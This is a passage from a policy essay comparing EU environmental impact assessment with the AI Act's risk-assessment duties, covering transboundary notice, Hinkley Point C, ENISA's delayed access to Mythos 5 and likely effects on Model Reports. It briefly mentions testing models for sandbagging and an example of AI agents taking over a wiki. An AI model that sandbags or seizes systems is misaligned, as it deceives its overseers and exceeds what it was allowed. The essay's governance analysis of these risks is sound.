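If a state transposes the directive badly, the doctrine of direct effect lets people rely on a provision of the directive against public authorities in a national court, as Delena Wells did over the English quarry. The provision must be sufficiently clear and unconditional, and the transposition deadline must have passed. The hospital association cannot use the Code in this way. It could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but a judge would have no obvious legal basis for ordering a company to produce a Model Report.

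The association might have more success with Article 55 itself, because a regulation can create rights against private companies. In *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could enforce an EU regulation's quality rules against a competitor in a civil court. An AI company could try a similar case against a rival that skipped its risk assessment. But the rival could argue that only the Commission may enforce Article 55.

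### Whether a voluntary code was the right choice

The usual argument for a code is speed. The code took about eight months to go from first draft to final text, while the EIA reform took four and a half years. But binding law can also move quickly. The AI Omnibus also took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus mostly changed deadlines and eased existing requirements, however, and legislators would probably have needed longer to agree on how to test a model for sandbagging.

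The Code is also hard to update. In August 2026, the Commission was still presenting the July 2025 text. According to the third draft, Signatories would have to sign any updates, so a company could refuse a stricter version. By contrast, a Member State that votes against an amendment to a directive still has to transpose it.

A code is better suited to technical detail. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the Code as the first major effort in the world to translate broad AI safety principles into practice. Few legislators could have specified how to bring out a model's full capabilities. But precise rules have limited effect if companies can ignore them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions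 were in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mainly in guidance and strategy documents. The EU's voluntary text is at least backed by a binding duty. None of the other jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models.

People disagree about whether industry's role in the drafting was a strength. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented it as one: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act leaves providers too much discretion. The drafting record supports both views. The drafters dropped performance indicators and took fundamental rights risks off the compulsory list, but they kept outside evaluation, which Gasiola describes as controversial.

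Legislation can weaken in the same way. Governments and the European Parliament dropped compulsory scoping and the use of accredited experts from the EIA reform. But voters can hold those politicians responsible for the result, which they cannot do with independent experts.

Gasiola thought the Code could clarify obligations that the Act left vague, while Kaplan thought it added uncertainty. Gasiola's view is more convincing for companies that sign, because they know which documents to prepare and how the AI Office intends to treat them. The public has much less certainty, since a company can decline to sign and never write a Model Report.

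The EU could reduce that problem without putting the whole Code into law. Article 55 could require every provider to write a report on each model, send it to the AI Office before release and keep it up to date. The Code would still describe the tests. The EIA Directive already divides the work this way. It requires a report and lists its contents, but leaves survey methods, such as how to count lapwings, to the ecologists.

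## Effects and duties across borders

EU law can require a report from a road agency or from a company that sells an AI model in Europe. It has much less power over a nuclear plant on the coast of a non-EU country or a model that its developer offers only to American customers, although both could harm people in the EU.

### Notice between neighbouring states

Environmental law deals with this problem by making governments warn each other. The main treaty is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), known as the Espoo Convention. The EU amended its EIA Directive in 1997 to match the Convention, as the European Commission notes in its collection of rulings. Article 7 of the directive sets out a very similar procedure for Member States.

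Suppose the wetland beside the planned motorway continues across a border, and a town on the other side takes its drinking water from it. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Notice.** The state planning the road describes the project, its possible effects across the border and the kind of decision it will make. It must do this as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.
2. **Reply.** The neighbour says whether it wants to take part. Under the Convention, a neighbour that does not answer in time loses the rights that follow.
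3. **Report and comments.** The neighbour receives the assessment report, and the two governments make sure that the town's residents can read it and comment before the decision.
4. **Consultation.** The governments discuss the effects and how to reduce them. Under the Convention, they can also discuss alternatives, including not building the road.
5. **Decision.** The state planning the road takes the comments into account, then sends the neighbour its decision and reasons.

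The neighbour gets a voice but no veto, so the road can go ahead over the town's objections.

A government might also send no notice because it has decided that its project will have no significant effects abroad. Under the Convention, the neighbour can then ask for information and, if the two still disagree, ask an inquiry commission for an advisory opinion. Romania did this over a Ukrainian canal in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the commission agreed that significant effects in Romania were likely. Article 7 of the European Union directive is more direct, because a Member State likely to be significantly affected can simply request the information. A government cannot use the directive's exemption for exceptional projects to avoid Article 7.

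The Convention lets governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm national security or commercial secrecy. Under the directive, the state planning the project sends only what its secrecy rules allow.

### Hinkley Point C

The British government approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, on England's Bristol Channel coast, on 19 March 2013. It had not notified Ireland or Germany, because it considered a severe accident too improbable to count as a likely effect of the project. An Taisce, an Irish heritage body, challenged this reasoning in the English courts and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2014.

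Another Irish group, Friends of the Irish Environment, complained to the committee that monitors compliance with the Espoo Convention. In 2016, the committee found that the UK had not met its obligation to discuss the impact of a nuclear accident with the affected public abroad, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016).

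The Convention requires notice of listed projects that are "likely" to cause significant harm across a border, and the dispute was about what "likely" means. The committee asked whether the UK could rule out significant effects abroad, rather than considering only how probable they were. If only probability mattered, a government that thought a reactor accident unlikely would never have to notify other countries, however severe the accident would be.

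In March 2017, the committee said the UK should consider refraining from further work on the site (The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*). But the committee's recommendations needed the support of the Convention's member states, which met in Minsk that June and did not endorse them.

A few weeks later, the British energy department (BEIS) sent Germany updated environmental information and gave it 12 weeks to comment, while denying any breach (*Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations*, 2017). The department said it would look at how regulators might address significant effects abroad if scientific evidence showed they were likely. Germany could therefore still influence how the plant was regulated, but more than four years after the consent it could hardly influence whether EDF, the French state-owned developer, should build it.

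A separate committee, which monitors the Aarhus Convention on public participation, also found against the UK in 2017. It upheld a 2013 complaint by Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German member of parliament, that the UK had given Germans no opportunity to take part in the assessment. According to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the ruling was very unlikely to affect the project.

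In February 2019, almost six years after the consent, the Espoo member states adopted a decision on the UK's compliance over Hinkley. Most decisions at the meeting passed by consensus, but this one needed a vote. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) records a three-quarters majority that included the EU and its Member States. It also notes that such decisions bind all parties, but construction continued after this one.

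The UK handled later reactor projects differently. According to the BEIS letter, its Planning Inspectorate had written to Germany by July 2017 about a plant planned at Wylfa Newydd in Wales, before the developer had applied for consent. In July 2020, the UK also notified other governments of the application for Sizewell C, on England's east coast. Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application* records that Ireland held a nationwide consultation and received the decision in July 2022. The complaints over Hinkley probably contributed to this change, but they came too late to give Ireland and Germany a say before Hinkley itself received consent.

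Governments still disagree about when they must give notice. In November 2025, the Espoo committee found that France had broken the Convention by extending the life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment. The member states were due to consider that finding in December 2026 (Joint Project, *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance*, 2025).

### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

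Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Act does not depend on a foreign government to send a warning. An American company that sells its model in France has the same Article 55 duties as a French one.

Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. The provider chooses the representative, but the Office can at least question someone within reach of EU law.

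The Commission can question OpenAI directly, without asking the American government, whereas under the Espoo procedure Ireland had to deal with the British government over Hinkley.

The Act mainly protects people in the EU. Article 55, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level". If a French company's model made it easier to attack hospitals in Kenya but not in Europe, that danger would fall outside the duty's stated scope. A provider could assess it voluntarily, and many catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, would reach Europe anyway. An EIA report, by contrast, must cover a project's significant effects across borders.

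The reverse problem arises when a provider does not offer its model in the EU. Suppose the company in the hospital example cancels its European launch and sells the model only in the United States, but half of the criminals who would have used it still get access through American accounts. The expected extra damage to European hospitals falls from €6 million to €3 million a year, but the company no longer has any Article 55 duties for that model.

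Another part of Article 2 covers foreign AI systems when people use their output in the EU. That rule does not mention general-purpose models, so it does not fill the gap.

Publishing a model's parameters makes the boundary even harder to maintain. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the models, but a criminal can ignore the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for that market anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. This makes the second company responsible for the European product, but it makes no one responsible for attacks from abroad.

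### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos models show how little the EU may be able to do about a model with restricted access. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 as a model that could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first, Anthropic gave access mainly to US partners, including government agencies, companies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model.

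Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access as well. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. After a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA access, but the EU first had to set up secure arrangements for using the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*).

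Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that new US export controls restricted foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models in mid-June. By 27 June, Anthropic had clearance to restore access for some American organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)).

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic's announcement and more than three months after its offer (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*), which Anthropic also withheld from the UK institute.

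The EU's security arrangements, the American restrictions and Anthropic's own choices could each explain part of the delay. The Commission has not said whether its new enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, helped to end it. It also has not said which configuration ENISA received, which matters because strong safeguards could prevent ENISA from seeing much of what the model can do.

The Next Web presents ENISA's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model as an early application of Article 55 of the AI Act, but the power to demand access comes from Article 92. The Commission's spokesperson attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

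### Whether a restricted release counts

The Commission could have used Article 92 only if the Act applied to Mythos 5, which depends on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. The Act requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity but sets no minimum number of customers, so a small release can count. Whether it does also depends on where the partners are located.

| Who uses the model | Is it on the EU market? |
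|---|---|
| A German bank, under a contract with the provider | Probably yes |
| An American bank, only in the United States | Probably no |
| An American bank, to check the software of its Frankfurt branch | Unclear; the contract is American but some of the use is European |
| ENISA, only to test the model | Unclear; the provider could argue that this is not commercial supply |

Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available only to approved partners since June. In September, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission was negotiating for something it had been able to demand since August.

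The Code's main deadlines also depend on placing a model on the market, so signing the Code does not resolve the question. It is easier to answer if the restricted model is a version of one already on general sale in the EU, because the Code generally treats versions as parts of the same model.

A provider should not be able to avoid the Act by calling its European customers "partners". But if a provider has no customers in Europe, the European Commission has to rely on persuasion. In July, the Commission said it would work with ENISA on a blueprint for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity. It also announced an EU capacity for evaluating models, which it expects to be operating in 2027. These plans could remove practical causes of delay, but they would not oblige a company to cooperate over a model it keeps out of Europe.

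### An Espoo-style duty for AI

A treaty could require the government of a provider's home country to warn other governments about a dangerous model before its release. Under such a treaty, the United States would have described Mythos's hacking abilities to the EU, invited comments and explained any decision to restrict access. ENISA could have used the time before release to help hospitals and power companies fix their software. The EU would have similar duties towards other countries if a French company developed such a model.

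The treaty would need a better trigger than likely harm. After Hinkley, a government could plausibly decide that a catastrophe is too improbable to mention. A test based on capability, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, would be harder to avoid.

The Espoo Convention itself would be a poor fit for AI models. It covers only activities that need a decision from a public authority, and neither the EU nor the United States generally requires approval before a company releases a model. The convention also excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature". Almost every country could claim that a powerful model might affect it, and a government could not hold separate consultations with all of them before each release.

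Governments would also have strong reasons to refuse. A model that finds unknown software flaws is valuable to intelligence agencies, and a detailed warning could help rivals or reach criminals before anyone fixed the flaws. If the treaty copied the Espoo exception for national security, governments could withhold the most useful information. The United States, where many leading developers are based, signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it.

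Countries might agree more easily to notify each other of accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires them to do this for nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It does not give other countries a say over a reactor's construction. A similar agreement for AI could have required the American government to tell Austria when it learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki from Graz. That would not have prevented the takeover, and OpenAI would first have had to tell the government. But such an agreement would give a country some protection against models that no company has placed on its market.

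## What the record of environmental assessment shows

Member States have assessed projects under EU law since the late 1980s, long enough for researchers to study the results. Whether assessment works depends on which result they look at. For the ski lift, the authority might follow every legal step and the developer might write a thorough report. The developer might also move the cables, or the authority might attach conditions it would otherwise have left out. Finally, more grouse might survive. Researchers know most about procedures and reports, and least about effects on the environment.

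### Procedures and reports

In 2009, the Commission concluded that all Member States had written the directive's minimum requirements into law and were applying them. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the proposal to reform the directive, shows that practice was uneven. Member States together carried out 15,000 to 26,000 assessments a year between 2005 and 2008, but Poland averaged 4,000 and Austria 23. Screening, the decision whether to assess a project, was a problem in 69% of the infringement cases that the Commission had opened over the directive. This suggests that authorities struggled most with screening, but it does not show what share of all screenings went wrong, because the cases depend on who complained and what the Commission pursued.

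The quality of reports has improved. Barker and Wood (1999), in *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries*, graded samples of reports from the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Ireland and Portugal. The share they graded satisfactory rose from 50% in 1990–1991 to 71% in 1994–1996. The EU did not amend the directive until 1997, so growing experience is a plausible explanation for the rise. But national procedures also changed during those years, and the projects in the two samples may have differed.

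Complaints about quality continued, and by 2012 national experts were telling the Commission that reports were often too descriptive and lacked the data needed to characterise a project's effects. Poor analysis can have physical consequences. The environmental report for the Derrybrien wind farm, for example, did not examine soil stability, although there had been landslides in the area.

### Changes to projects

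Even a good assessment report is of little use if the developer builds exactly what it had already planned. In *EIA as Regulation*, Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen (2005) looked for changes to Danish projects before the formal application, during the assessment and in the required mitigation measures. Changes made before the application are easy to miss. If the ski-lift developer moves the cables away from the grouse before contacting the authority, the official file describes only the new route.

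The same three researchers had studied Danish screening in 2003. According to the Commission, almost half of the projects they investigated changed when environmental impacts were identified, and most of the changes were preventive. *EIA screening in Denmark* (Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv, 2005) concluded that screening in effect regulates projects, and can do so cheaply. A developer who hopes to avoid a full assessment has a good reason to remove the harm first.

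The Danish results call for caution for two reasons. Christensen and colleagues found that assessment did not seem to have made regulation more holistic or proactive than Denmark's existing planning and environmental laws, so those laws might have produced some of the same changes. Denmark's system was also unusual because, as *Theorising EIA effectiveness* explains, the authority, not the developer, was responsible for producing the report. An authority with that responsibility can press for changes while preparing it.

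In the European Commission's 2010 public consultation on the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, 63% of the 1,365 respondents said the directive always or often protected the environment effectively, but 47% said it only sometimes led to significant changes in projects. The Commission thought developers often made minor changes late in the process when they should have prevented the harm at the design stage.

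More recent examples come from the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a study of the revised directive in which three consultancies examined 12 full assessments and 11 screenings in 17 Member States. In Denmark, a developer redesigned a biogas pipeline to protect a local bat species. In Latvia, the assessment of a quarry led to a 500-metre protection zone around a nearby nuclear reactor.

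The people interviewed reported environmental benefits in all 12 full assessments, but the way the cases were selected weakens this evidence. The consultants had planned 30 case studies and had to drop many because developers did not reply or refused to take part. Developers whose assessments had gone well were probably more willing to be interviewed. The consultants also selected only completed procedures, and none of the 12 projects had been refused consent.

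### Decisions and surveys of opinion

Christopher Wood and Carys Jones studied 40 British planning cases in the 1990s and concluded that assessment had influenced decisions gradually, without transforming them. For other countries, much of the evidence is the opinion of people in the field.

*Environmental assessment in The Netherlands* reports on an online survey of 443 people and 20 interviews. The dominant view was that people carry out assessments because the law requires them to, and decision-makers seldom did more than the law prescribed. Even so, most respondents thought that assessment raised awareness and helped protect the environment. These findings are consistent, because people can benefit from a procedure they would not have chosen. But many people who answer such surveys work on assessments and may overrate their own work.

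Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019) used a similar survey in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders* to allow comparison with the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark. They noted that researchers still know relatively little about how the features of a country's system affect the results. That gap matters here because the AI rules copy some features of environmental assessment and omit others.

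### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Audits of forecasts are rare, and the best-known ones are old. In 1984, Ron Bisset reported on 791 predictions made for four British projects, including two oil terminals, before the directive existed. Only 77 could be checked, and 57 of those were probably accurate. The main fault was therefore that more than 90% of the predictions could not be checked, either because they were too vague or because the later data were too poor.

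In Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact assessments, predictions specific enough to test were 44% accurate on average. Average accuracy was 33% where the actual impact was worse than predicted, compared with 53% for the rest.

Neither audit shows whether assessment improved the environment, and the Commission's 2012 and 2024 documents give no figures for the environmental benefits. In the 2024 case studies, people mentioned benefits such as less noise and cleaner water, but nobody could quantify the gains to human health.

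### The missing comparison group

To measure how assessment affects grouse, a researcher would need to compare assessed ski lifts with similar ones built without assessment. Such lifts are hard to find, because the law requires assessment for the projects most likely to do harm. A simple comparison of assessed and unassessed projects would make assessment look damaging, since assessed projects tend to be larger and in more sensitive places.

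Comparing projects just above and just below a legal threshold may not isolate the effect of assessment. Pig farms with more than 3,000 places always need an assessment, but a farmer can build 2,990 places to avoid it, and farmers who do this may differ from the others in ways that affect pollution. Smaller farms can also need an assessment after screening, so the group below the threshold may include assessed farms.

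Few European studies have a comparison group. Most describe what happened, compare reports from different years or ask people for their opinion. Cashmore (2004) wrote that assessment appeared to offer more in theory than it had delivered in practice, and that is still a fair summary of what researchers can demonstrate. Researchers could get better evidence on parts of the process. The researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors at random, and a Member State could assign the experts who review environmental reports the same way.

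### Delay, cost and defensive reports

Critics have clearer numbers on their side. The Commission's two studies give these average durations in months:

| Step | Published 2012 | Published 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screening | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Scoping | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| EIA report | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Consultation | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Decision | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Total | 11.6 | 20.6 |

(The 5.7 months for the decision combine 3.5 for the reasoned conclusion and 2.2 for development consent.)

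The time for the report hardly changed, so the increase came from the other steps. A heavier workload does not explain the increase, because the number of assessments fell in most of the countries that provided figures for both periods. In Poland, it fell from about 4,000 a year to 1,100. The consultants suggest that projects may have become more complex.

The totals show the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Each total adds up averages from different groups of countries and applies to a project that goes through every step. Only four Member States gave an average for development consent, and the two studies used different questions.

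Direct costs are modest for most projects, though waiting can cost a developer much more. In 2012, the Commission estimated that an assessment cost the developer about €41,000, or 1% of the project's cost. Of the assessment cost, 80% went on the report and 17% on revising it. In 2024, estimates ranged from €10,000 in France to between €130,000 and €400,000 in Denmark.

Ten Member States blamed delays on a lack of staff, expertise or resources, and eight on missing or poor documents. In a study of permits in 14 Member States, the European Commission found that projects had to deal with three to eight authorities. In 76% of cases, developers said this added several months or more.

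Reports have also grown longer. *Making an impact*, published by the British professional body IEMA, attributes this partly to developers' wish to avoid legal challenges. In IEMA's survey, a quarter of respondents thought the length made reports less useful to everyone, including specialists, and two-thirds thought it made them less useful to local communities. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore make a report both more complete and harder to read.

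Environmental critics complain that authorities rarely refuse a project. The Commission acknowledged in 2012 that assessment is not meant to stop projects, even harmful ones. Nobody collects refusal rates for the whole EU, and the figures Member States must send the Commission do not include them.

### What a low refusal rate can hide

Defenders reply that developers expect scrutiny and change their plans before an authority has to refuse them. Suppose developers consider 100 ski lifts in a country with a strict authority. They abandon 15 because they expect a refusal and apply for the other 85, after moving 40 of those to less sensitive slopes. The authority refuses two, or 2.4%. In a neighbouring country with a lax authority, developers apply for all 100 lifts as first planned, and the authority also refuses two, or 2%.

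The refusal rates are almost the same, even though the prospect of assessment changed or stopped at least 55 plans in the strict country and perhaps none in the lax one. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about whether assessment changes or stops plans.

The Danish screening results support the defenders' argument, but the argument is easy to abuse. A developer who moves a ski lift to get better snow can still credit the environmental assessment. Researchers can tell whether the assessment prompted the change only if they talk to developers early or see the discarded plans.

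### The proposal to speed up assessments

On 10 December 2025, the European Commission responded to the complaints about delay. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites competitiveness and geopolitical pressure as reasons to speed up permits while keeping high environmental standards. The European Parliament's official summary, *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, refers to the finding in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy that slow and uncertain permits hold back critical projects.

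The proposed regulation would set maximum time limits for screening and assessment, which authorities could extend in exceptional cases, according to Chambers' *Commission proposal for a regulation to speed up environmental assessments*. People would keep their access to the courts under the Aarhus Convention. McCann FitzGerald's *The EU's proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* notes that the faster procedure would cover all sectors, with further advantages for "strategic" ones, including data centres. The buildings where companies train AI models could therefore get quicker environmental assessments.

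*Call for caution* (2026), a critical briefing addressed to Member States, argues that the Council's draft compromise of June 2026 does not deal with the main cause of delay, which it says is a shortage of staff and expertise. This goes slightly further than the 2024 study on which it relies. Member States mentioned staffing more often than any other reason, but the consultants had too little data to link staff numbers to duration. Still, a deadline does not add staff or expertise, and an authority that lacks them may have to choose between missing the deadline and approving a report it has not properly examined.

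The briefing also objects to the compromise's rule on extensions, which would require an assessment only if an extension's effects were "similar to or greater than" those of the original project. A quarry that produces 100 tonnes of dust a year could then add 60 tonnes, and later another 60, without an assessment of either extension. Increases in risk could add up in the same way along a chain of safe reference models.

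Politis' *Council of EU Reaches Common Position on Simplifying Environmental Rules* reported that the Council left this regulation for further work when it agreed its position on other parts of the package. Parliament adopted its position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. According to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, the text also calls on the Commission to propose revising the EU's two main nature protection laws. Parliament still has to negotiate the final regulation with the Council.

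### Model Reports will probably improve, at least in form

The environmental record supports several predictions about Model Reports. Each of them depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

Reports should get better with practice, as they did in the eight countries, and AI companies will get that practice quickly. A company that releases six models a year will write more reports in two years than many road agencies write in ten. It will learn which sections the AI Office expects and which omissions lead to questions.

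But practice only helps if someone points out the mistakes. An environmental authority can demand missing information, residents can object, and a court can annul the consent. Consultants can also read their competitors' published reports. An AI company sees only its own Model Reports in full, and the AI Office does not have to comment on them. Outside researchers cannot repeat Barker and Wood's exercise on confidential documents, although they could grade the system cards companies publish.

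The Office could fill much of this gap if it made feedback a priority. The Commission estimated in 2012 that environmental authorities spent an average of 32 working days on each assessment. The Office's 36-person unit would have 132 days for each model under the earlier assumptions about staff and releases.

Tests of AI models also go out of date faster than wildlife survey methods, and feedback cannot change that. A method for counting lapwings that was good in 1990 is still good, but a cyber test that was hard enough for last year's model may be far too easy for the next one. Companies may therefore become better at writing reports while the risks become harder to measure. Missing sections will probably become rare within two or three years, but it is much less certain that the evidence in those sections will improve.

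### Most changes will come before the AI Office sees the report

If the Danish pattern holds, companies will make most of their changes before they submit anything. A Model Report describes a finished model, so a reader may see few signs that the assessment made a difference.

In environmental assessment, this effect depends on developers expecting someone to find the problem and being able to fix it more cheaply now than later. AI companies have some reason to expect scrutiny, because the Commission can fine them and outside evaluators may find what their own staff missed. But they face less pressure than a ski-lift developer, who needs the authority's consent and whose neighbours may sue.

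AI models also differ from construction projects in when they are easy to change. A motorway's route is easy to change on paper and almost impossible to change once the road is built. An AI company can add a filter or restrict access the day before release, or a month after it. The expensive decisions concern the training run, and companies make them before the full assessment begins. The Code's assessment is therefore likely to lead to added safeguards more often than to a decision to train a different model. The Commission made a similar complaint about environmental assessment in 2012, finding too much late mitigation and too little prevention.

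Crediting the Code with these changes will be difficult because many of its practices began in the companies. The AI Office could get better evidence by asking for test results from training and comparing them with the final report. If a model's hacking score led the company to delay a release or add a safeguard, the AI Office could see from the earlier results when the company knew about the score.

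### Few models will be stopped, and this will prove little

Orders to withdraw a model will almost certainly be rare, just as refusals seem to be in environmental assessment. But the absence of an order means less than the absence of a refusal, because model providers, unlike ski lift developers, do not need an authority's consent to go ahead.

If the Office received 60 Model Reports in a year and the Commission ordered no withdrawals, the public record would not show whether the Office had studied all 60 and found the risks acceptable, or had studied ten and never got to the other 50.

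The defenders' argument about anticipation could also apply to AI, since a company might cancel a dangerous model if it expects trouble. But competition discourages this, because an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers within weeks. A developer who gives up a ski lift rarely sees a rival build it on the same slope a month later. Companies also delay models for many other reasons, such as cost or disappointing performance.

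The Office could make the numbers more informative by publishing how many reports it examined in depth and how many releases companies delayed or restricted because of their assessments. With so few providers, it might have to combine several years of data so that readers could not identify a particular company's product.

### Follow-up could be stronger, but many forecasts will be hard to check

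Follow-up has been the weak point of environmental assessment. In 2012, the Commission found that authorities often failed to check whether mitigation measures worked. By that stage, developers already had their consent and authorities had moved on to other applications.

This prediction applies least well to AI, because the Code's monitoring duties are stronger than those in environmental assessment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also see how people use it every day, whereas a road agency needs field surveys to find out how a road affects birds.

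Even so, the forecasts that matter most may be impossible to check. In the hospital example, criminals make 200 attempts a year and two succeed without the model. With the model and its safeguards, the company expects 3.2 successful attacks. Assuming attacks occur independently, the chance of at least three successful attacks in a year is about 62% if the forecast is right and 32% if the model makes no difference. The company could therefore learn very little from a single year with three successful attacks, and it would have even less evidence if it replaced the model after two months.

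The attacks could also happen anywhere in the world, and the criminals might have used several companies' models. Ecologists studying a road's effects can compare a wetland near the road with a similar wetland that has no road, but nobody could find a similar world without the model.

Bisset's audit suggests that companies should write predictions that later data could contradict. Most of the old environmental predictions were useless to an auditor because nobody had written them this way. A Model Report that rates the risk to hospitals as "moderate" has the same fault. The forecast that safeguards will stop 80% of attempts is much better, because the company can have experts attack the safeguards every month and compare the results with that figure. If the true share had fallen to 45%, the company would learn within weeks, long before anyone could see the difference in the number of hospitals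 attacked.
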